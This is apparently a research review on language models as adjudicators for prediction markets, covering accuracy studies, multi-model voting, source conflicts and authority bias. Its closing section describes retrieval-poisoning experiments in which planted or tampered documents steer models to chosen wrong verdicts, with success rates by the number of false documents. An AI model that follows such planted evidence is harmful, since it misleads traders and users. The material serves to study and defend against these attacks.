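The comparison with people is also less clear than it looks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two fields, gives 98.2% as the accuracy of human answers to UMA's oracle and compares it with Chainlink's 89.3%. But UMA describes the 98.2% as the share of answers that nobody disputed, which can differ from accuracy because people can miss wrong answers and dispute right ones. A better benchmark is the accuracy of at least 95% that UMA's whitelist of proposers still required in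 November 2025, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The bot's better figure would just meet that standard. However, people choose which questions to answer, so their figures are selective too.

The overseer also checks the market price. If traders put the chance of the opposite outcome at 85% or more, it marks the bot's answer as unsafe and sends it back. UMA values this as a filter for bad data, since an answer based on a garbled sports feed will usually conflict with the odds. But it also makes the judge depend on the traders whose bets it is settling. While Maduro traded at 95% after the Venezuelan vote, the overseer would have rejected an answer of "No", which is how the market eventually settled.

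The veto also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Shortly before settlement the favorite usually wins, so a rule of always backing the favorite might score well without any evidence. UMA publishes neither the accuracy of that rule nor the bot's accuracy without the veto. The bot also had help because it started work only after a person had proposed an answer, a sign that evidence probably existed. When UMA released these figures, the bot was posting its recommendations on X, and people made the actual proposals.

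### Markets that somebody disputed

Wen and colleagues tested models only on disputed prediction markets, where an adjudicator is most needed. They collected data on 140,582 Polymarket markets in October 2025, found 558 with at least one dispute, and kept the 259 that had reached a final result. Five models searched the web for each market and gave a verdict three times, and the majority verdict counted as the model's answer.

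| Model | Agreement with the final settlement | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, which is too few to rank them. The differences in stability are larger. GPT-4o changed its answer between runs on more than a third of the markets. That is a problem for the a16z crypto essay's proposal to write a specific model into each contract, because the essay's argument depends on traders being able to predict the model's habits, including its mistakes. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since the search version of GPT-4o changed its answers less often than the ordinary version but matched fewer settlements.

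Accuracy on disputed markets was nearly 90%, surprisingly close to the 89.3% that Chainlink's system achieved on a general sample. This may be partly because disputed markets are often not hard to judge. UMA reports that more than 80% of disputes concern timing, meaning that someone proposed an answer before the event was over. For example, if someone declares a winner in the third quarter of a basketball game, another user will object, but anyone can look up the final score by the time the market settles. Sport accounts for 31.5% of the disputed markets that Wen and colleagues collected, the largest share of any category.

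Many of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote of UMA's token holders. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a settlement. On Polymarket, a case goes to a vote only after a second dispute, so a market with that history settled because nobody disputed the second proposal. They present their results as a test of whether models can reproduce UMA's votes, but do not report how many of the markets went to a vote.

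Chepkova reports that some voters had bets on the markets they were judging, so where a vote settled the question, a model's agreement with the result is a doubtful measure of truth. For example, a model that answered that Zelensky had worn a suit would be marked wrong, though several large news outlets had called the outfit a suit. The mismatches therefore include both the model's errors and the voters', and separating the two would require checking each mismatch.

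The models may also have seen the answers, as in the fact-checking tests with unrestricted search. The 259 markets had all settled by late October 2025, and the press had covered some of the disputes widely. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, and relied on them to follow that instruction. Kota's method of removing late documents before they reach the model is much safer.

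The study does not report how many of the markets settled as "Yes". If 80% had settled as "No", a program that always answered "No" would have beaten both versions of GPT-4o. The evidence probably did make the top three models more accurate, but readers cannot tell by how much without knowing how the outcomes were split.

### Two wrong verdicts

Kota's thesis shows how models arrive at a wrong verdict. One contract paid out if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, rose above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. The index did rise above that level, but the three models answered "No". The search had returned ten documents, all forecasts or projections from 2023 and 2024. The models reasoned correctly that a forecast is not evidence that the index had crossed the line, but this did not justify answering "No". The period was over and none of the documents covered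 it, so the evidence supported neither answer.

Another question concerned budget reconciliation bills, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. It was whether the first one to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The market had settled as "Yes". According to the documents, the House's bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate's would add more than $200 billion to that, for a total of roughly $825 billion. All three models found these figures and recognized that the cuts would probably pass the threshold, but they answered "No" because no document confirmed that a bill had become law.

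Kota classifies the Medicaid error as a bias towards caution that all three models share, but a gap in the search explains it at least as well. The rule required a law, and the ten documents the models had did not include a report that the president had signed one. A human clerk with the same documents might also have hesitated, but could have searched for more.

In both cases the models treated missing evidence as a reason to answer "No". Kota encouraged this by requiring a yes or a no and telling the models to use their best judgment when the evidence was ambiguous. All four of the wrong verdicts that Kota describes in detail are "No" answers to questions that had settled as "Yes". This tendency does limited harm in a sample where most outcomes are "No", but it would do more in a market where a "Yes" is likely but poorly reported. A trader who held "Yes" contracts there would lose money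 because of a bad search. Kota recommends letting the models abstain, which would have been the right response to the S&P 500 documents.

### Why three judges were barely better than one

Combining several judges is an old remedy for individual error. Suppose that three judges are each right 82% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

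0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

Kota tested DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a model from OpenAI. Individually, they matched between 81.2% and 82.4% of the settlements. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have matched about 91%, but it matched only 82.9%. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence, so that a very sure model could outvote two doubtful ones, raised this to 83.4%.

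The gain over the best single model is one percentage point, or 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota calls it statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with debate, not with a single model. It is also unclear which OpenAI model took part, because the description of the experiment names GPT-5 Nano, a small model, while the results tables name GPT-4o.

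Most of the expected gain disappeared because the models failed on the same questions. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong on about 0.6% of the questions, or 7 of the 1,189. They gave the same wrong answer on 114. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

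Kota suspects that models with similar training data have similar blind spots. The three models also read the same documents, which is a simpler possible explanation for their shared errors, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the S&P 500 case, the documents lacked the share prices, and different models would not have supplied them. If each model had run its own search, the errors might have overlapped less.

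Voting can also do worse than the best single model. On the 80 questions about elections, the best model matched 95.0% of the settlements and the three-model vote matched 91.3%. On some questions, only one model was right and the other two outvoted it.

### Did debate make the models worse?

Kota also had the three models debate. Each model gave an answer, read the other two models' reasoning without knowing which had written it, and could then change its answer. The majority verdict after the debate matched 76.1% of the settlements, about seven percentage points below plain voting. Kota's explanation is that models gave up correct answers after reading confident but wrong reasoning. In earlier experiments that Kota cites, debate raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%, perhaps because a wrong step in a calculation is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a news story.

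Kota's own counts do not support this explanation. The models gave 3,567 answers in the first round and changed only 88 of them in the second. Of those 88, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. These changes imply that each model was already 75 or 76% accurate before it read anything from the others. The same models had scored 81 to 82% when Kota tested them alone on the same questions.

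The drop therefore happened before the debate and came from some other difference between the two set-ups. One possible cause is the instructions, since Kota wrote separate ones for the debating models. The experiment is weak evidence that debate does harm.

The test is somewhat better evidence that debate between models does little good. The models initially disagreed on 187 questions. After reading each other's reasoning, they agreed on 58 of these and were right on 57% of those 58. They still disagreed on the other 129, where the majority was right 53% of the time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists how to reconcile several models' answers under real workloads and attacks as an open research question.

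### How many cases to leave to people

Disagreement between models is more useful as a warning. When Kota's three models agreed before any debate, they were right 88.3% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right 57.8% of the time. A system could settle the questions on which its models agree and escalate the rest. A stricter system could also require high confidence before settling a question.

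| What the system decides itself | Decisions | Coverage | Agreement rate | Errors | Cases left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree, average confidence above 0.91 | 563 | 47% | 97.9% | 12 | 626 |
| Models agree | 978 | 82% | 88.3% | 114 | 211 |
| Everything | 1,189 | 100% | 82.9% | 203 | 0 |

Moving from the strictest policy to the middle one adds 415 decisions and 102 errors. About one in four of the extra verdicts is therefore wrong, a higher error rate than the averages suggest. Confidence helps to predict accuracy only when the models agree. When they split, the majority was no more accurate when average confidence was high than when it was low.

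Twelve errors in 563 decisions may be tolerable where people can object before the verdict takes effect. But a reviewer would have trouble spotting these errors, because all three models agreed and were confident, and nothing in the output would flag a problem. The accuracy of the whole system also depends on the people who decide the remaining 626 cases. If they got 95% of them right, they would add about 31 errors, for a total of 43, or 3.6% of all the questions. They may well do worse than 95%, since the models have already decided the easy cases.

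These figures are also somewhat optimistic. Kota set the confidence threshold at the median for the same questions used to test it, and did not try it on new ones. A threshold chosen on Kalshi's 2025 questions might perform differently on another platform, or with models that express confidence differently.

A platform might also try to use the wording of a question's rules to predict, before anyone trades, whether it is likely to be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules and dates of 549 markets that were later disputed and 549 that were not. Given twelve worked examples, the models classified between 40% and 57% of the markets correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and less from unclear wording.

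*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a 2026 post on the newsletter Free Systems, describes a more successful attempt. The researchers collected 10,000 rules from Polymarket and Kalshi and had GPT-4.1 grade them from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, such as an unnamed resolution source. They then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from the grades. When given one disputed and one undisputed Polymarket contract, the model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest predictors of a dispute were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and an unnamed resolution source.

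The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Free Systems team trained its predictor on thousands of real outcomes, and picking the riskier of two contracts is easier than judging one alone. More importantly, the team left out disputes that UMA had dismissed because the proposal came too early. Wen and colleagues kept those, so their models often had to guess from the text of a rule whether someone would propose an outcome too early. GPT-4.1 may have remembered some of the famous disputes when it graded their rules, so the newer result needs a further check, which the team plans to make on contracts that have not yet settled. Bad wording may also not be the cause of disputes, since events that are hard to call may also be hard to write rules for.

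### Newer models and a human check

Other researchers have automated the settlement of forecasting questions, which resemble market questions except that no one bets money on them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used a system of web-searching models to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and settle them the following January. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked into each question, one with different instructions from the other two. When they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

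The reference labels came from an expert forecaster instead of a platform. The forecaster settled 100 of the questions, picked at random, and spent an average of 13 minutes on each. The system got four of them wrong. It gave one false "Yes" and one false "No", and it gave verdicts on two questions that it should have annulled (declared void). The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

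That is far better than the 17% in Kota's replay, probably in part because the models were stronger and could run their own searches. The questions were also easier. The system had drafted 14,073 and kept only those that passed several checks, including one in which an agent had to be "very certainly" sure that another agent could settle the question. Few markets on a disputed election or a contested town would pass these checks. They suited Bosse and colleagues, who work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting tools, and wanted clean questions for testing forecasters.

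The agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70, and the third, which had different instructions, disagreed with each of them on about 100. Rewording the third agent's instructions therefore made it a little more independent than another copy would have been, at no extra cost.

Abstention remained a weak point. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, which saw only the cases on which the Gemini agents disagreed. The human expert thought that 3 of the 100 checked questions needed annulling, one of them because the American government shutdown had stopped data collection. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions would need annulling, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate. Bosse and colleagues observed that the Gemini agents tended to accept extracts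 from search results at face value without checking whether the rule allowed the source. If a market's rule names one resolution source, this can produce the wrong verdict even when the extract is accurate.

If each case took 13 minutes, as it did for the human expert, people would need about 136 hours to review the 626 cases that Kota's strictest policy escalates, compared with 258 hours for all 1,189. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at about half a cent per question.

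The newest models in any of these tests, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. Models have improved much since then, so the error rates here probably overstate those of late 2026, especially for mistakes with dates and failed searches. Better models would not fix contested labels, and models that search better are more likely to find the published settlement during a replay.

Some developers use models to settle live markets without having run such tests. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes a market in which the person who creates a question chooses a model from a list and writes its instructions for settling the question. Creators can pick an open model that runs in a controlled environment, so that anyone can repeat the run and check that it gives the same answer. This protects traders from an operator who misreports the model's verdict, but not from a model that gives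 the same wrong answer on every run. Gensyn gives no accuracy figure, though its trials suggested that vague instructions are the easiest way to get a wrong settlement.

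## Experiments in which honest sources contradict one another

It is hard to tell why a model gets a settled market wrong, because the rule, the documents and the label all differ from case to case. Researchers therefore also run controlled tests, in which they give a model a few documents that contradict one another and record what it does. They call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. The sources disagree because one is out of date or mistaken, because experts differ, or because the researchers changed a detail to create a conflict, not because anyone is trying to win a bet or spread a lie.

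*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches return contradictory evidence for about a quarter of questions, even when the question is clear.

### What makes a page convincing

An early test came from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected real web pages for each side. They then showed a model one page arguing "yes" and one arguing "no", and recorded which side its answer took. Each page met at least five opponents, in both orders, which gave it a win rate:

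win rate = contests in which the model's answer matched the page ÷ all contests the page entered

In four of the five models tested, pages that closely matched the question won more often. Edits that made a page look more relevant also raised its win rate. Adding features that people tend to find persuasive, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had no effect or lowered the win rate.

This does not establish that models ignore credibility. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and dates, so a model often had little information about who had written a page. The instructions also required a yes-or-no answer, even when the two pages did not really conflict. For example, one page said coral snakes live in Africa and another said they live in the southern United States, and both were right because they described different snakes.

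### Why the kind of conflict matters

A good answer to the coral snake question would combine the two pages, but if one page were wrong, combining them would be a mistake. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a test around the difference between these two cases in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. They ran 458 questions through Google Search, kept about nine results for each, and had trained annotators classify the disagreement.

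| Kind of disagreement | Example | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answers plainly | 161 |
| Answers that are compatible | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combines them | 115 |
| Opposing opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describes both sides neutrally | 115 |
| Old against new | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Uses the newest figure | 62 |
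| Error against fact | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the wrong source | 5 |

An adjudicator can use most of this scheme, but a neutral account of both sides does not settle a market. Giving one amounts to abstaining, which is appropriate if the market's rule allows it.

Models are only moderately good at identifying the kind of conflict. The best in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators on 65.3% of the questions. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3%.

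The two studies got very different results on how well the answers themselves handle conflict, so this is less certain. Cattan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, using step-by-step reasoning, described both sides properly on only 36.2% of the questions about opinions or research. Telling the model the correct kind of conflict raised this to 87.9%. Khatri and colleagues tested the same model without step-by-step reasoning and got 82.4% without telling it the kind of conflict.

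Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers, but Khatri and colleagues report that their grader was more lenient. People who checked 100 of the new answers judged about 90% of them appropriate, which somewhat supports the higher figure. At the least, the 36% is not a settled measure of how models treat contested questions.

The scheme has a gap where an adjudicator most needs help, in cases where a source corrects an earlier error. In the earlier example, a statistics office corrects its March unemployment figure in June. The March figure was wrong when it was published, though the conflict resembles one between old and new information. An adjudicator needs the June document if the rule depends on what unemployment was in March, but the original if it depends on what the office announced that month. The five natural cases of error are too few to show whether models can make this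 distinction.

Khatri and colleagues created more error cases by taking 96 questions on which the sources agreed and changing one source for each question to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the problem as a false source in 52.1% of these cases and gave a false alarm on 3.1% of the unaltered versions. This task was easier than telling which of two lone reports is wrong, because the other sources still agreed with one another.

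### Conflicts that never reach the answer

A model may also answer as if its sources agreed. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested this with contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. For instance, one article said in one place that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and in another that only two do. Neither passage is more credible, so a correct answer reports both numbers without choosing between them. The researchers wrote 253 questions about such contradictions and graded five models' answers to 48 of them by hand.

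When the models were given only one of the two passages, they repeated that passage's answer 83 to 98% of the time, whichever passage it was. In a live system, the verdict would therefore have depended on which passage the search returned. When given both passages, the best model, Llama 3 70B, reported the conflict on 5 of the 48 questions. Most of the other answers gave only one side or favored one.

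Asking the models to watch for contradictions raised Llama's score to 21, but GPT-4's only from 3 to 5. Llama improved mainly where the passages openly disagreed. It still missed most conflicts that took some reasoning to detect, such as subtracting the deaths on the liner Lusitania from the number aboard and comparing the result with a stated number of survivors.

More recent models do better but still miss most conflicts. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, gave 13 models business questions in fields such as law, medicine and finance, with contradictory documents in 309 cases. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the conflict most often, in 44.3% of cases, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it in 26.9% and GPT-4.1 in 18.5%.

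Explicit instructions seem to help models a great deal in recognising conflicts. About a third of the cases included instructions on matters such as citing sources and handling conflicts, and all 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts in those cases. Miao and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so those cases may have differed in other ways. The instructions helped much less when the documents did not contain the answer. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer only 42.7% of those questions. This suggests that a prompt can more easily get a model adjudicator to report a contradiction than to say that the evidence is missing.

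Models do much better when the task is broken into small comparisons. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with one document at a time and record whether the document supported it, contradicted it or did neither. Software then marked the claim as conflicting if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it. This method caught 90% of 1,280 conflicting claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of 1,013 others. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to bad labels in the test data.

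The researchers then used the method to check answers that three other models had written to 100 contested questions. For slightly more than half of the claims in those answers, some of the supplied pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. An answer could avoid this by acknowledging the disagreement, since both sets of pages would support a claim that covers both views. Asking for balance lowered the share of such conflicts by less than two percentage points, and one version of the request raised it for Qwen3-32B.

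The two results can't be compared directly because different models did the checking and the writing. Still, they are consistent with Xu's finding on AVeriTeC claims, where models that had picked a side could often identify the conflict when asked about it separately. An adjudicator would probably do better to check for conflicts in a separate step before asking the model for a verdict.

### Which sources carry weight

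In real documents, a source's reputation is hard to separate from what it says and how well it is written. To separate them, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and companies. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. They credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and asked 13 open models which detail was correct.

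They measured how much the names of the sources changed the answer:

source preference = probability of answer A with the sources named − probability of answer A without them

If a model gives table A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders, so any tendency to choose the first table would cancel out.

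The 13 models largely agreed with one another. Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users below both. Eleven models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and all 13 favored a table with a named source over one marked as having none. They also tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

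Few of the models abstained when they should have. In one version of the experiment, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no source names, this was the only defensible answer, because the two tables disagreed and were equally plausible. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so current ones may abstain more.

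Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its verdicts. Schuster and colleagues asked each model about 15 pairs of source types, and in 38 of the 195 total comparisons, the model's stated preference was the reverse of the one it had shown when resolving conflicts. Telling a model which sources to trust may not work either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that source preferences sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple prompt changes often failed to override them.

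Preferring reputable sources can help a model answer accurately. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) collected 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of varying authority. Answers became considerably more accurate when a model first chose the most authoritative pages and discarded the rest.

The models judged a site's authority better from its name alone than from its name and text together. When Qwen3-8B scored lists of sites, the correlation between its scores and PageRank, a standard measure of authority, fell from 0.67 to 0.29 once it could also read an extract from each page. PageRank rates a site by the links it receives from other well-linked sites, so it measures standing on the web, which is related to reliability but distinct from it.

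### Repetition, order and dates

Schuster and colleagues also found that repetition could overturn the models' preference for government. They set one government table against social media accounts in three ways:

| Evidence on the social media side | Average shift compared with a single account |
|---|---|
| Two accounts agree, and the table appears twice | 33.9 points |
| One account, and its table appears twice | 30.0 points |
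| Two accounts agree, and the table appears once | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media version. In the third, they stayed with the government's version. The extra copy strongly influenced the models even though it added no evidence, while the extra witness had almost no effect.

This is a serious weakness in an adjudicator that reads the news, where many reports repeat a single claim, as they did after the Venezuelan vote. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect by up to 79% on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and kept most of the preference for government. Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would solve the problem in this experiment, where the copies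 were identical, but it would be harder on the open web, where reporters reword the same story.

The order of the documents matters less, at least for recent models. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its classification of the conflict on 9.4% of the questions, compared with 3.4% when they ran the same input again. They also tested 11 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. These changed their answers on between 5.4% and 42.1% of the questions, depending on the model. Average accuracy hardly moved in most cases, because about as many answers improved as got worse. But the verdict in a particular dispute could still change because a search engine listed the same pages in another order.

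Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date in one run and added a ranking by recency in another, and neither change significantly altered any model's accuracy. They suggest that the models recognise old pages by their content, such as the phrases "as of" or "former". If so, a stale page without such phrases could easily pass as current. Supplying dates may therefore not solve the problems with time that Chainlink and Kota both reported. However, the test included only 55 questions with outdated sources, and the models had to identify the kind of conflict, not give a verdict.

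### When the authoritative source is wrong

No published experiment appears to test directly what models do in a case like Venezuela's, where other evidence contradicts the most official source. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts, so neither the government nor the social media account was right. Their results show that models defer to official sources, but not how many errors this causes. Yao and colleagues used real facts but chose topics on which obscure websites tend to spread misinformation, so trusting authority should work well there.

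The closest test sets a source against the model's own memory. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then asked these questions again with a short note that attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note turned 45 to 88% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no rise in its rate of wrong answers.

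How a source was described had a large influence on the models' answers. In all five open models, a tentative suggestion changed the fewest answers and a claim of verification changed the most. In most of the eight models, that claim also had more effect than a user's claim to be an expert. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. The models accepted a wrong answer more often, and were more confident in it, when the person endorsing it had more expertise.

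These results are worrying, but they do not measure what would happen in a real dispute. The models saw a claim that contradicted what they had learned in training, but no rival document. Deferring to a verified source is often sensible then, since a model's memory may be wrong or out of date. In a dispute about last week's events, a model has no memory of the answer but may have tally sheets, photographs or other reports. It might then defer less to the verified source, or it might discount the other evidence because it comes from less official sources.

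There is even less evidence on disputes between two official bodies, such as an electoral council and a supreme court. *CLASH* (2026) comes closest, with a system that looks for contradictions within an organisation's own policies. Four models voted on possible contradictions, then people checked the shortlist against the documents and confirmed five across two organisations. For example, one regulation denied employees without permanent status any right to contest their dismissal, while another let them file a grievance if a regulation had been wrongly applied. This is evidence that models can help find conflicts between official texts, but the study didn't test which text a model would follow.

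### Defer to the named source or weigh everything

Suppose people bet in a prediction market on whether a bridge will reopen by 1 June, and the market's resolution source is the transport agency's website. On 2 June the website still lists the bridge as closed. A local newspaper reports that cars crossed on 31 May, and a bus company says its buses did too.

One position is that the adjudicator should answer "No", because the rule names the agency. Everyone could read the rule before betting, and anyone can check the website. The adjudicator also does not need to judge whether the newspaper is honest, which reasonable people disagree about. This approach has two drawbacks. The verdict will be wrong about the bridge if the agency was slow to update its page, and whoever controls the page can decide which bettors get paid.

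The other position is that the adjudicator should weigh all three sources and answer the question people thought they were betting on. Suppose that the agency's website is right 95% of the time, that the newspaper and the bus company are each right 85% of the time, and that before seeing any of them both outcomes seemed equally likely. If the three sources make their errors independently, the odds that the bridge had reopened are:

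(0.85 ÷ 0.15)² ÷ (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 32.1 ÷ 19 = 1.69

That is a probability of about 63%, so "Yes" is the better answer, though it would be wrong more than a third of the time. If the newspaper got its story from the bus company, however, the two reports count as one. The odds then fall to 5.67 ÷ 19, or about 0.30, and the probability drops to 23%, which makes "No" the correct verdict on the same three documents.

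Weighing evidence therefore depends on knowing which reports are independent, and the experiments on repetition suggest that models are bad at this. Weighing evidence also makes the verdict harder to predict, since another model, or the same model given the documents in another order, might decide differently. A close case like this one would be worth escalating.

Researchers disagree about how freely a model should choose which sources to trust. Wan and colleagues note that users may not want a model to decide for them whom to trust, and mention limiting searches to trustworthy sources as one solution. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), which concerns an Icelandic-language service, presents the choice of whether to limit searches as a trade-off between coverage and trust. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good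 but warn that lobbyists can capture them, and argue that no ranking of sources suits every context.

Making a model less deferential to sources also risks making it reject correct information. Kumar and Chopra found a pattern of internal activity linked to endorsements by a source, and subtracted it while the model ran. In Qwen3.5, this cut the share of wrong answers that followed the source from 42.7% to 5.2%, but in Gemma 4 it had almost no effect. They did not check whether the altered models still accepted correct information from a source. A model that did not would be useless for settling new disputes, because nearly everything it knows about them comes from documents.

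The rule for the bridge market could combine the two positions by following the agency's website unless the agency corrects it within a week, or unless two outlets with their own reporters at the scene contradict it. A model would then have to apply a stated order of sources and recognise when an exception applies. The experimental evidence on whether it could is mixed. All of Miao and colleagues' models reported conflicts better when given explicit directions, but in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, instructions on credibility often failed to overcome the effect of repetition.

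## Experiments with planted evidence

Unlike the experiments on honest conflict, studies of retrieval poisoning include an attacker who wants a particular verdict. The researchers choose a question and a wrong answer, plant documents that favor it, and count how often the system gives that answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) made planting false texts in a searchable collection the standard test. Its attack added five false texts per question to a collection of millions and succeeded 90% of the time. A model reads only the few documents that the search returns, so the share of false documents among those is more informative than their share of the whole collection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that such attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber texts with the correct answer among the retrieved documents.

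### Raising the share of false documents

In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied that share directly. They took 638 claims from fact-checking sites, news outlets and official bodies. The claims covered politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. For each claim, a software agent collected evidence from web searches, Wikipedia, news sites, research papers and social media. A model then suggested one of six labels (true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain), and human annotators confirmed or changed it.

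In each test, the system received three documents from the claim's pool. The researchers replaced none, one, two or all three of them with false documents. They kept the claim and its label the same, so any fall in accuracy came from the documents.

The experiments tested two models with four methods of checking claims. With the "direct" method, the model gives a single judgment. With RAFTS, it writes arguments for and against the claim before judging it. With SAFE, it splits the claim into single facts and checks each one, and with STEEL, it assesses the evidence in several stages. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that exactly matched the label, averaged over three kinds of false document.

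| Model and method | None false | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | 52.7 | 41.5 | 34.5 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAFTS | 49.8 | 38.0 | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE | 46.2 | 28.1 | 20.3 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, STEEL | 52.5 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 50.2 | 40.9 | 29.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7 | 16.9 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
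| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2 | 23.6 | 17.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 9.4 |

One false document lowered the direct method's score by 9 to 11 points and the score of RAFTS on GPT-5.4 by about 35. The elaborate methods did not generally protect against false documents. With one or two false documents, the direct method had the highest average score for both models. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, however, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

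Tampered versions of genuine documents reduced accuracy more than invented documents did. Averaged across every share of false documents, accuracy was 19.4% with tampered documents and about 25% with invented ones. A check on whether a document looks like the work of a real news outlet would probably miss the tampered ones, which did the most harm.

Many of the wrong verdicts were near misses, so the fall in accuracy doesn't directly measure how often the attacks succeeded. When one of three documents had been tampered with, RAFTS on GPT-5.4 matched only 9% of the labels exactly. On a second score, which gives partial credit for nearby labels, it got 61 out of 100, compared with 83 on clean evidence. Its typical error was a step or two along the scale, such as rating a true claim "half true", rather than a full reversal.

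The scoring also penalizes caution. When all three documents are false, an adjudicator with no other information should abstain. But the label stays the same, so "uncertain" counts as an error for nearly every claim. The last column therefore mostly measures how often a model sticks to what it already knew.

### What one false document can do

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured attack success in finer steps in *TriShieldRAG*. They gave three models, from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, the same five documents for each of 100 general-knowledge questions and had the models vote.

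| False documents among five | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The steepest rise came with the second false document, well before the false documents were in the majority. The models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. This is a problem for letting a system settle the questions on which its models agree, a policy suggested by Kota's results. The models may agree only because the documents are consistent, as they will be if one attacker wrote them all.

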